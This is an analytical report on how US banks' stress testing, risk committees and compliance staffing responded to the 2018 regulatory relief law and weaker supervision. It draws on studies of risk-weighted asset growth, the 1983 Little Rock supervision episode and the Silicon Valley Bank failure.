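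Banks kept the tests partly because they were cheap. Craig Sanders, a partner at the accounting firm Moss Adams, told Bank Director that stress testing was not usually among the larger expenses in a bank's internal audit budget. Banks had already paid for the systems, and he did not expect many that had invested in a risk committee to give it up either. Sanders had an interest in making this argument, since Moss Adams sponsored the survey and sells services to hundreds of financial institutions. But Wintrust, a bank near Chicago with $31 billion in assets, also planned to keep its tests for the time being. Its head of enterprise risk, Kerris Lee, called stress testing "a control in itself".

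Banks that ran stress tests without ever being required to are better evidence, because they had no sunk compliance costs to protect. In 2019, 76% of respondents from banks with less than $10 billion in assets said their bank ran a yearly stress test. Bryn Mawr Bank Corporation, with $4.7 billion in assets, had begun testing its commercial property loans every quarter, using scenarios the Federal Reserve publishes for much larger banks. Amalgamated Bank, with $4 billion, tested individual loans as well as the whole portfolio and used the results to set limits on its riskier lending. "Stress test" can mean many things, and some of these tests must have been simple, but many banks evidently find some kind of test worth its cost.

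Reported budgets show no lasting cut. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the median compliance budget was $2.4 million for 2019, $2.0 million for 2020 and $3.0 million for 2021. The median cybersecurity budget was $1 million for each of the first two years and $3 million for 2021. Each median is based on fewer than ten people's answers, so the changes could easily be noise. Compliance budgets also cover work that the 2018 law did not change, such as money-laundering checks.

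### The pandemic brings more testing

In January 2021, nearly a year into the coronavirus pandemic, 82% of respondents to Bank Director's *2021 Risk Survey* (2021) said their bank ran stress tests every year, up from 75% in 2020. Of those, 60% had increased the number or depth of their scenarios because of the pandemic.

Most of the increase came from banks that the 2018 law did not affect. *In Tough Times, the Tough Stress Test* (Haslett, 2021) highlights the change at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, where the share testing yearly rose from 76% to 89%. Above $10 billion, the share rose from 94% to 100%, a difference of one respondent. Few of these larger banks had stopped testing, so the share had little room to rise, but most of them made their tests more demanding.

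Haslett describes a smaller bank, TBK Bank in Dallas, which had $6 billion in assets and was not required to run stress tests. It specialised in unusual lending, such as advancing money to companies against their unpaid invoices. In the first half of 2020 it ran several pandemic scenarios, which led it to increase its safety margin by setting aside more money for bad loans and raising new capital. In the second half it added an analysis of what it would do if depositors suddenly withdrew their money.

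The timing of voluntary stress tests is less encouraging. A test becomes more valuable to a bank once its managers can see a recession, so a bank that decides for itself will test hardest when trouble has already arrived. By then capital is usually harder to raise, although TBK managed to raise it. A yearly requirement makes banks test in quiet years too, when preparations cost less but banks are least inclined to make them.

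### Larger banks took on more risk

The best evidence on whether the law changed what banks did with their money concerns the larger group. Chronopoulos and colleagues used the accounts of 91 holding companies for the 21 quarters from the start of 2015 to March 2020. They compared the 20 companies that had assets of $50 billion to $250 billion just before the law passed with the 71 that had $10 billion to $50 billion. They left out companies above $250 billion because the rules for those companies stayed the same.

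The researchers measured risk by the growth of risk-weighted assets. Regulators multiply each asset by a weight that reflects how risky they consider it. Typically, $100 million of business loans counts in full, the same amount of home mortgages counts as $50 million, and cash counts as zero. A bank that sells government bonds and lends the money to property developers has the same total assets as before but more risk-weighted assets, so it needs more capital to keep the same capital ratio.

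Interest rates and the economy changed as well as the law, so comparing the 20 larger companies before and after it would not isolate its effect. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. In an invented example, risk-weighted assets at the larger companies grow by 1% a quarter before the law and 2.5% afterwards, while growth at the smaller companies slows from 3% to 2.5%. Growth rises by 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and falls by 0.5 points in the smaller group, so the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 2 points a quarter. The estimate is good only if growth in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

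With many banks and quarters, the same calculation becomes a regression:

growth in risk-weighted assets = β × (larger company, after the law) + bank's traits + company effect + quarter effect + error

The term in brackets equals one for a larger company after the law passed and zero otherwise, so β is the difference in differences. The company effect accounts for lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious tradition. The quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all banks at once, such as a rise in interest rates. The bank's traits include its reliance on deposits, cash, dividends and provisions for bad loans.

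Chronopoulos and colleagues estimated β at 1.95 percentage points a quarter (standard error 0.44), or nearly 8 points a year. This is a large effect, since the average company's risk-weighted assets grew by about 2.5% a quarter over the whole period. Over the eight quarters after the law, it compounds to about 17%. A bank with $80 billion of risk-weighted assets would have had about $13 billion more than otherwise.

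The extra growth came from assets that regulators consider risky. Assets with a risk weight of 100% grew 3.3 points a quarter faster than at the smaller companies, while the researchers found no clear change in assets with weights of 20% or 50%. Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as promises to lend later, also grew faster.

The larger companies' ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell by about 1.4% a quarter relative to the comparison group. For a bank that began with a ratio of 12%, that would mean about 10.7% after two years. Together with the estimated increase in risk, this decline suggests that the larger companies added some capital, but much less than they needed to maintain the old ratio.

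There was weaker evidence of actual repayment problems. Loans 30 to 89 days overdue rose slightly, though the increase only just passes a lenient statistical test, and loans overdue for longer showed no clear change. This is expected two years into an expansion, when new loans have had little time to go bad. The companies' share prices rose relative to book value, so investors seem to have liked the combination of higher profits and higher risk.

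### How far to trust the comparison

The main result held up under many checks. The researchers dropped banks close to the $50 billion line, matched each larger company with a similar smaller one, and shortened the period to a year on either side of the law. The estimates ranged from about 1.6 to 2.5 points a quarter. As it should, the effect disappeared when they pretended that the law had passed at the end of 2016, and when they assigned banks to the two groups at random. The shorter period gave the highest estimate, so the result can't have come from March 2020, the last month of the full period, when companies were drawing heavily on their credit lines as the pandemic began.

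The comparison group is a more serious weakness. Chronopoulos and colleagues call the companies with $10 billion to $50 billion "unaffected", but these companies had just been excused from stress tests and, if listed, from having a risk committee. The study therefore compares a large loosening with a smaller one. If the smaller companies also responded by taking more risk, the true effect on the larger ones exceeds 8 points a year. Some of the smaller companies probably did grow faster, since crossing $50 billion no longer brought the full set of stricter standards. The estimate could instead be too high if their growth slowed for some unrelated reason, as in the invented example, where their slowdown accounts for a quarter of the measured effect. This is hard to check because the researchers report only the gap between the groups, not how fast each one grew.

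The treated group also combines companies that got relief at different times. Chronopoulos and colleagues found that the gap opened soon after the law passed, but most of the legal relief for companies above $100 billion was still 18 months away. Managers may have acted in anticipation, or examiners may have already relaxed. Companies between $50 billion and $100 billion, such as the owner of Silicon Valley Bank, may also have accounted for most of the early change. With only 20 companies in the group, splitting it further would leave too few to tell which explanation is right.

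The result may also reflect more lending rather than more risk, because risk-weighted assets grow when a bank makes more loans of the same quality. The shift towards assets with full risk weights and the falling capital ratio both suggest that the larger companies became riskier, but risk weights are a rough measure. A business loan to a sound manufacturer carries the same weight as one to a shaky developer.

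The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR), a US research group that comments on financial rules, describes what looks like the same behaviour as a success in its *Study of Capital and Liquidity Reforms and Bank Lending* (2024). It found that exempted banks lent 13% more than non-exempted banks in the 18 months after the threshold rose, or $70 billion in additional loans. The estimate by Chronopoulos and colleagues implies about 12% more risk-weighted assets over the same length of time. The two figures measure different things, but both indicate that the exempted banks expanded. The studies differ on whether customers' gain from the additional loans was worth the thinner cushion behind them, though neither weighs one against the other.

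The lower capital levels seem to have lasted. *Fed 'tailoring' led to larger, less capitalised regional US banks* (2022), from the trade publication Risk.net, found that several mid-sized lenders that benefited from the law had reported falling capital ratios ever since. The analysis has no comparison group and covers the pandemic, so it supports the direction of the earlier finding but is weak evidence about the cause.

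Evidence from share prices is harder to reconcile with the other findings. A later study looked at 25 steps towards looser rules between 2016 and 2018 and found that bank shares rose by an average of 1.41% more than expected in the three days around each. The gains were larger at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and only those small banks improved their capital strength afterwards. A discussant's critique, *Why this study deserves our attention*, points out that the pattern is reversed at the large banks, which were the ones being deregulated. The study attributed this partly to sunk costs, presumably because large banks had already paid to comply and had less to gain, but the discussant found that explanation insufficient. He also noted that nearly all the events fell within 11 days of a Federal Reserve meeting, which moves bank shares for other reasons, and that a rise in share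 prices cannot show that looser rules benefit anyone besides shareholders. This last objection applies equally to the higher share prices that Chronopoulos and colleagues report.

The peer-reviewed version of their study, *Regulatory oversight and bank risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2023), appeared in the Journal of Financial Stability with the same sample period and conclusions.

### Did they spend less on safety?

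A bank could take more risk without cutting safety investment, for example by keeping every risk officer and approving more loans. Chronopoulos and colleagues measure safety spending most closely through what they call compliance expenses, the share of non-interest expenses that goes to data processing, accounting and auditing, and consulting and advice. This share fell by 0.85 percentage points at the larger companies relative to the smaller ones, or about 15% of the sample average of 5.76%. For a bank with $1 billion a year in non-interest expenses, that drop would save $8.5 million a year.

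This is a rough proxy for safety investment. It leaves out the salaries of risk staff, which are probably the largest part of that investment, and includes computing for ordinary customer accounts, which has nothing to do with safety. The figure is zero in at least 5% of the observations. No bank of this size runs without data processing, so some companies must have recorded these costs under another heading. The share can also fall because other spending rises, for example if a growing bank hires more lenders. The estimate is barely statistically significant, with a standard error half its size.

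Even so, the size and direction are plausible. Consultants and outside auditors are easy to cut because the bank can let their contracts run out. A company that no longer had to write a living will could save on lawyers and consultants without cutting the committee, the CRO or the staff. If that happened, much of the saving came from doing less paperwork. The accounts cannot show how much of that paperwork had made anyone safer.

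### Whether the surviving committees reduce risk

The survey evidence that banks kept their risk committees comes from banks below $50 billion, while the evidence of rising risk comes from companies above that size. No one has shown that the same banks kept their committees voluntarily and still took more risk. But companies above $50 billion were still required to have a committee and expanded into riskier assets anyway, so it is unclear how much a risk committee limits risk.

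The case in favour rests largely on work by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, who in 2013 published an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer (CRO), if the CRO was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the CRO's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. Having directors with banking experience and a board risk committee that met often also raised the score. Companies with high scores before the 2008 crisis had smaller extreme losses during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Across 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller extreme losses in the next.

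This could mean that strong risk officers make banks safer, or that cautious boards appoint strong risk officers and would have avoided the worst loans anyway. Dodd-Frank helps separate the two explanations because it required risk committees at banks that had chosen not to have one. In a 2024 study, Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds with banks just below. With both methods, they found that neither a risk committee nor a chief risk officer reduced risk.

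Chronopoulos and colleagues cite a contrary 2020 study by Jiang, in which the committees set up after Dodd-Frank lowered several measures of bank risk, including the risk of extreme losses. Comparing banks across a size threshold also has limits, because other rules began at the same sizes and a bank approaching $10 billion might set up its committee early. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues' design deals more directly with the problem that cautious banks choose stronger oversight, so it deserves more weight than a simple correlation between committees and safety.

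Whether a bank keeps its risk committee seems to depend largely on why it has one. Before Dodd-Frank, large banks with complicated businesses were more likely to have one, while banks with plenty of capital or a lot of financial expertise on their boards were less likely to. This makes sense if boards were weighing costs against benefits. A bank that mostly lends to local firms can follow its risks through ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives depends on forecasts and models that no accounting standard covers, so it has more use for directors who will question them.

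Banks that formed a risk committee only when the law required it showed no fall in risk afterward. Banks that had formed one voluntarily had smaller extreme falls in share price, although their shares were more volatile from day to day. Among these banks, those whose committees had more expertise in risk had fewer bad loans and earned more for shareholders relative to the risk they took. In the 2008 crisis, however, banks with a voluntary committee did no better than banks without one on share returns, volatility or bad loans, and they earned a lower return on assets.

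A risk committee can still be useful if it doesn't lower risk. A board that trusts its risk measurements may sensibly decide to take more risk. In interviews of more than an hour each, the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees said they questioned senior risk staff directly, dealt with supervisors, and worked through problems that a full board had no time for. They also said that regulatory compliance took up a great deal of their time and shaped much of the agenda. Repeal would have removed part of that burden for a bank with $30 billion in assets. Its directors could have used the time to examine the loan book more closely, or held shorter meetings.

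This evidence complicates the sunk-cost account of why committees survived. The boards most likely to drop a committee after 2018 were those that had set one up only because they had to, and the evidence suggests they would have lost little protection by doing so. Boards that had wanted a committee anyway had no reason to close it. The 93% of committees that survived must include both kinds, and those kept only because closing them was awkward probably provide the least protection.

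One finding suggests that good internal oversight can partly replace outside rules. In the conference version of their study, Chronopoulos and colleagues obtained governance scores for 74 of the 91 companies from the data provider Refinitiv. The added risk after the 2018 law was smaller at companies with better scores. The scores cover areas such as board independence, executive pay and shareholders' rights, so they provide little information about risk committees in particular. The researchers also used each company's latest score because they lacked a full history, so the same pattern could appear if banks that stayed cautious after 2018 later earned better scores for it.

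## What happens when bank supervisors ease off

The 2018 relief law ended some duties. Supervisors can also ease off while every rule stays in force, by examining a bank less often, looking less closely or waiting longer before they act. The bank must still have a CRO, for example, but is less likely to face action from supervisors if the CRO's staff are too few or too inexperienced to do the job.

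Both kinds of loosening lower P, the expected penalties avoided, in the decision rule V + P + qR > C. Suppose the staff who check a bank's risk models cost $3 million a year and prevent $2 million a year in losses. If there is a 50% chance that examiners would notice the staff were gone, and the resulting criticism would cost the bank $4 million, P is $2 million. The total benefit is then $4 million, so the bank keeps the staff. If the chance falls to 20%, P falls to $0.8 million and the total to $2.8 million, so the bank would save money by cutting them, leaving aside the cost of rebuilding the team.

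After a repeal, a bank can openly close its whole risk office. When only supervision weakens, the legal duty remains, and any examiner can see at once whether the bank has a chief risk officer and a risk committee. Experienced examiners need several weeks to judge whether they do their work well. Weaker supervision therefore gives a bank a reason to keep the visible parts of its risk function and spend less on the rest.

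### How a finding makes a bank spend

The Federal Reserve gives a bank a reasonable period to resolve a "matter requiring attention" but requires it to address a stronger finding, a "matter requiring immediate attention", at once, according to *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a report by the Fed's inspector general.

Banks have reason to act on examiners' findings because neglecting them risks a lower rating, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. In August 2022 examiners lowered Silicon Valley Bank's overall and management ratings from 2 to 3. The next month the Fed declared the bank and its parent company "not well managed", which restricted the parent from buying other financial companies. The next step is a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank agrees to fix specific problems. For a bank that wants to expand, these consequences can cost far more than hiring consultants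 to resolve a finding.

Silicon Valley Bank spent money in response to supervisors' findings. It built a new test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, hired risk officers from larger banks and replaced its chief risk officer. Supervisors who are reluctant to lower a bank's rating weaken its incentive to make such investments, even if they write as many findings as before.

### A district that lost its supervisors

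The effect of supervision is usually hard to measure because supervisors pay most attention to banks that already look risky. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying an office move in 1983. Their 2018 working paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, describes the design and reports the figures that follow.

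In 1983, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings institutions, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. That September, the one in Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas, mainly to be near a major airport. It offered its employees little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief. Most of the eleven who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 institutions in five states.

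A separate group of federal examiners, who checked the institutions' books, had smaller staff losses. Even so, examinations per institution fell by 28% in the district while the national average held steady. The true decline was larger because many of the later examinations lasted less than a day instead of several days. Recruitment was slow, partly because the Reagan administration ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983.

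The move had nothing to do with the health of the local institutions, and federally chartered institutions faced the same rules in every district. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare institutions in the five states with those elsewhere from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, land development and construction, including investments through subsidiaries. Congress had only recently let savings institutions expand into these areas, and few of their managers knew the business.

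After the supervisors left, this share rose by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The average savings institution had net worth of only about 3.5% of its assets, so it would become insolvent if it put an extra 7% of its assets into risky investments and lost half of that money.

The district's institutions also grew 15% to 21% more than others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, which would have made them look safer to an outsider, but the improvement came only from greater use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to institutions elsewhere.

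In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign. Enforcement actions rose, and the district's additional risk-taking stopped growing. This timing is strong evidence that supervision was the cause. Because Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, Kandrac and Schlusche also tested whether the oil industry could explain the result. Arkansas institutions took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although neither state produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and showed no such change.

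The researchers estimate that the loss of supervision raised the odds of failure by 30%, which implies about 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the deposit insurance fund. They call this a naive calculation, which applies the link between risky assets and failure in other districts to the extra risk in the affected district. Failures there also cost more relative to the institutions' assets, partly because insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

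These figures probably overstate what an ordinary staff cut would do. The district lost 77% of its supervision division almost at once, whereas the cuts at US bank regulators in 2025 and 2026 were mostly much smaller. The district's institutions also had little capital and new powers to make risky investments. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, a study of modern banks by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, similarly found that banks that received more supervisory attention had less risky loans and steadier results, without lower growth or profits. Neither study measured spending on risk staff, so banks may have taken more risk without cutting their risk functions.

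### Silicon Valley Bank from 2018 to 2023

At the end of 2017 Silicon Valley Bank had about $50 billion in assets, the size at which the Federal Reserve's tougher standards then began. Its managers and examiners had started to discuss the move to those standards when Congress passed the 2018 law. In July 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. The bank stayed with examiners who specialised in smaller banks, and the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General found that the bank did not develop a plan to meet the tougher standards. The higher threshold delayed closer supervision by at least three years, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure.

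This fits the sunk-cost argument, since Silicon Valley Bank had yet to pay for a large-bank risk programme and could simply wait.

The assets of the bank's parent then rose by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Most of the money came from technology start-ups and their investors. By the end of 2022, 94% of deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, so these customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds issued or backed by the government or its agencies. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose.

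The hours that supervisors spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even as the bank grew. Examiners rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, strong. Yet their April 2020 letter described an immature risk function that lacked authority, tools and resources, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the bank's parent company).

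In 2021 the bank passed $100 billion in assets, and a larger and more experienced team took over its supervision. The team's first liquidity examination produced six findings that November. The team considered lowering the bank's governance rating but put off the decision because its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. It lowered the rating in August 2022.

The bank had an internal limit on how far a rise in interest rates could reduce its economic value, meaning the value of its assets minus the value of its debts and deposits. It had breached limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed the model used to measure this risk instead of selling bonds. The new version assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. Deposits that stay at low interest rates become more valuable to a bank when market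 rates rise, so they offset more of the bond losses in the model. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds.

Between March and July 2022, managers also removed the bank's hedges, contracts that protected its income if interest rates rose. They expected rates to fall and wanted to take the profit.

In February 2022 the chief executive told supervisors that he intended to replace the chief risk officer, whom both the bank and the supervisors considered too inexperienced for a bank of its size. She left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. A committee of senior risk officers ran risk management in the meantime, but many of them were new and still learning about the bank. The bank appointed Kim Olson in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

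A regulation required the bank to have a qualified chief risk officer. Supervisors could have cited the bank for leaving the post vacant but chose not to, because it was looking for a replacement. The vacancy removed a layer of oversight during a dangerous year, but it can't explain the failure alone, because the bank had been breaching its interest-rate limits for years and had begun removing its hedges before the officer left.

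In response to the findings of November 2021, the bank built a new internal liquidity stress test, which it failed repeatedly from July 2022. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Managers took some steps to borrow more, but in October they also changed the model's assumptions, which cut the estimated need by about $13 billion. The supervisors knew of the changes and planned to examine them in 2023.

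When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The table groups the findings by subject, using the Federal Reserve's published list.

| Subject | Open findings | Of these, needing immediate attention | Oldest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems and data security | 13 | 5 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Lending and capital | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
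| Board, internal audit and risk programme | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Suppliers, trust services, money laundering and sanctions | 5 | 2 | February 2021 |

Fifteen of the findings had been open for at least 16 months. After lowering the bank's ratings in August 2022, supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, but more than six months later they still had not delivered it.

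On March 8, 2023, the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

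### Did looser oversight cause the failure?

Nearly everyone who investigated the failure puts most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors. They disagree about the 2018 law and about whether the Federal Reserve had discouraged its examiners from acting firmly.

The Federal Reserve's reviewers partly blamed both. They calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short the following February. It would also have had to deduct unrealised losses on some of its bonds, lowering its regulatory capital by $1.9 billion. It would have faced the Fed's own stress test before 2024.

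The bank could not have paid out 85% of its deposits in two days even if it had closed the 9% gap. The earlier rules might have helped by making the losses harder to ignore while there was still time to sell bonds or raise capital. The reviewers make a similar argument, but acknowledge that the bank might have stayed smaller to avoid the stricter rules.

The reviewers' evidence of a softer stance comes mainly from interviews. Supervisors repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021, for example, they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. That specific decision is stronger evidence than general complaints from staff who had just missed a large failure and had reason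 to blame their superiors. The reviewers had not supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review acknowledges that they wrote it in under seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight.

The inspector general's report, published five months later, gives a different account of the same decision. According to the report, examiners consulted the Fed's Board and California's regulator and then chose to monitor the bank's progress. It faults the examiners for failing to adapt as the bank grew, for the poorly managed handover to the large-bank team and for paying too little attention to rising interest rates.

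The law firm Davis Polk argues that the inspector general largely cleared the 2018 changes. In its interpretation, the law reduced supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and a softer culture was not to blame at all. It also points out that the inspector general had more time than the Fed's reviewers and was more independent of the supervisors.

This reading is reasonable but incomplete, because its concession about the 2018 law matters more than it suggests. The bank spent about three years in that size range. When it grew past $100 billion, it was unprepared for the tougher standards, and its new examiners were slow to overturn the satisfactory ratings they inherited. However, its assets nearly doubled again during 2021, so much of its growth came after it had passed $100 billion. The inspector general did not name the softer supervisory culture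 as a cause, but that doesn't show the culture had no effect.

Supervisors were slow to act well before 2018. The Federal Reserve review cites a 2011 inspector general's study of 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011. Many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make directors fix them. A softer stance therefore probably worsened an existing habit.

Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when the stance changed, denied that he had told examiners to go easy. He said he had urged them to spend less time on routine administrative matters and more on interest-rate and liquidity risk. Similarly, a witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examinations had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners needed better priorities more than new rules. The open findings partly support this view. Thirteen concerned computer systems and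 data security, and only one, issued four months before the bank failed, concerned interest-rate risk. But examiners had also issued six findings on liquidity in 2021, which the bank had not resolved. Davis Polk concedes that outsiders cannot judge Quarles's account without a public record of what he told the staff.

The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* points to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases rather than the 2018 law. Higher rates did cause Silicon Valley Bank's losses, but every bank faced the same increases. Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed because bonds and other securities made up 55% of its parent's assets, compared with 25% at other large banks, and because few of its deposits were insured.

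The dispute matters for the OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule on examiners' findings, and for the Fed's comparable guidance. Under that standard, examiners could still have issued binding findings about the missing CRO and the failed liquidity test, since both appeared to violate regulations. The broader criticisms of the board and the risk programme would have been harder to justify. In August 2022 supervisors agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat, because its financial results still looked satisfactory. Supporters of the new standard could reply that it would have directed attention to the bond losses sooner. But examiners would have had to recognise the danger before it showed up in profits, which they failed to do.

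### A risk function on paper

For most of this period, Silicon Valley Bank had everything that a survey of risk practices would cover: a chief risk officer (until April 2022), a board risk committee, written limits, stress tests and internal auditors. The risk committee received reports that the bank was breaching its interest-rate limits, though the Fed's reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew.

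The risk staff had little power to make anyone act on such reports. The group responsible for financial risk tended to work with the business units instead of challenging them. Internal auditors found errors in the interest-rate models but lacked the standing to get them fixed. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

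This one case shows that a bank can have a chief risk officer, a risk committee and a stress test and still be badly protected, but not how common that is. It also isn't a clear example of a bank cutting its safety investment when supervision eased, because the bank's risk function seems to have been too small from the start and to have fallen further behind as the bank grew.

Managers changed the models in 2022, even though supervisors were spending far more hours on the bank than before and stricter rules were coming into force. Supervisory pressure had led the bank to build a more demanding liquidity test, but when the bank failed it, managers eased the assumptions. A supervisor who checks only that a bank has a test, or that it is within its limits, may therefore encourage the bank to change its measurements instead of reducing its risk.

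This also limits what surveys such as Bank Director's can reveal. In 2021, Silicon Valley Bank could truthfully have told a surveyor that it had kept its risk committee and stress tests. The evidence that they were not working was in supervisory records, which the Fed normally keeps confidential and released only because the bank had failed.

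## Bank risk and compliance staffing since 2008

A bank can keep its chief risk officer and still cut the staff who check its loans, payments and models. Staff counts would show such cuts, but large US banks seldom say how many employees work in risk or compliance. The best substitutes are government estimates of employment by occupation and surveys of executives' plans.

Compliance staff check that a bank obeys the law, for example by looking for payments that might be money laundering. Their work overlaps with that of risk staff, though most large banks put the two in separate departments.

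### Hiring after the crisis

Shortly before the crisis, US banks and other deposit-taking institutions employed 6,640 compliance officers and 3,670 financial examiners, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2007 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Despite the job title, most financial examiners work for private firms. They review balance sheets, loan documents and minutes of meetings to check that their employer follows financial law.

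By May 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the figures at 7,870 and 11,530. The two groups together had grown by 88%, while total employment at these institutions had fallen by 6%, to 1.68 million. A 19% drop in the number of tellers accounts for nearly all of the net loss. Banks were therefore adding staff in these two occupations while cutting costs and automating work.

Multiplying the headcounts by average pay gives a salary bill of about $630 million in 2007 and $1.44 billion in 2016, not adjusted for inflation. The bill rose from 0.8% to 1.5% of all wages at these institutions. These figures exclude software, consultants and senior managers.

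Most of the growth came several years after the crash. In May 2011 deposit-taking institutions employed only 3,820 financial examiners, 4% more than in 2007, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Congress had passed Dodd-Frank the previous summer, and regulators took years to write the detailed rules. The timing suggests banks hired more in response to rules and fines than to the crash, although many had little money for hiring in 2009 and 2010.

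The table collects the Bureau's estimates. The group of employers widens in 2017 and again in 2025, which exaggerates the growth at those points.

| Date | Compliance officers | Financial examiners | Employers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 6,640 | 3,670 | Deposit-taking institutions |
| May 2011 | – | 3,820 | Deposit-taking institutions |
| May 2016 | 7,870 | 11,530 | Deposit-taking institutions |
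| May 2017 | – | 14,560 | The same, plus related firms such as loan brokers |
| May 2018 | – | 19,490 | The same, plus related firms |
| May 2019 | – | 22,490 | The same, plus related firms |
| May 2023 | 14,050 | – | The same, plus related firms |
| 2025 | – | about 31,000 | All lenders and related firms |

The numbers of compliance officers can be compared like for like. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for 2023 is 14,050, up 85% from about 7,600 in 2007, if the 2007 total includes the 960 at related firms given in the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Activities Related to Credit Intermediation*.

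Each of these estimates pools three years of surveys, which limits its use for tracking change over time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Bureau also changed its list of occupations between 2010 and 2012, so part of the growth may be relabelling. Between 2007 and 2016, the number of "financial specialists, all other" at deposit-taking institutions fell by 9,350, more than the 7,860 increase in financial examiners. The bank figures also omit many headquarters staff at banking groups, because the Bureau counts head offices as a separate industry.

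In May 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that deposit-taking institutions and related firms employed 13,530 people to measure credit and market risk. These workers are the closest match to a bank's risk function. The 2007 and 2016 tables have no separate category for them, so the estimates show how much compliance staffing grew after 2008 but not how much risk staffing did.

### The cuts of 2017

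In 2017 global banks began to cut compliance jobs for the first time since the crisis, according to The Star's *Banks trimming compliance staff as US$321bil in fines abate*. Royal Bank of Scotland planned to cut up to 2,000 of the staff who screened new customers for warning signs, and UBS was also using computers to do the work of compliance staff. The article mentions waning penalties, new technology and pressure to cut costs, without separating their effects. Technology was probably the main cause at Royal Bank of Scotland, since it still checked new customers and was only digitising the process.

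Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates show no such cuts in the US. The estimated number of financial examiners at banks and related firms rose by 54% between May 2017 and May 2019. However, the two banks named in the article are European, and customer checks are often done by clerks, whom the Bureau would count under other occupations.

The estimates also do not show that banks kept hiring after the 2018 relief law. Most of the increase had already appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for May 2018, the month the law passed. The May 2019 figure pools surveys going back to late 2016, so much of it describes staffing before the law. It rules out a collapse in staffing soon after the law passed, but not a modest cut.

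In 2025 lenders and related firms employed 44% of the country's 70,000 financial examiners, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Examiners*. In August 2026, well into the current loosening, the Bureau still projected 9% growth in the occupation over the decade to 2035, partly because banks need to comply with federal regulations. The Bureau's *Compliance Officers* projects 4% growth for compliance officers across all industries. Ten-year projections are a poor guide to short-term hiring, so the evidence on 2025 and 2026 has to come mainly from surveys.

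### What executives expected in 2025 and 2026

Bank leaders had noticed the loosening by early 2026. In its risk survey, Bank Director (2026) found that 28% of respondents considered regulation a top risk, down from 55% a year earlier. Thirty-eight percent thought their main regulator lacked staff or other resources, and 35% thought their most recent examiner was less experienced than earlier ones.

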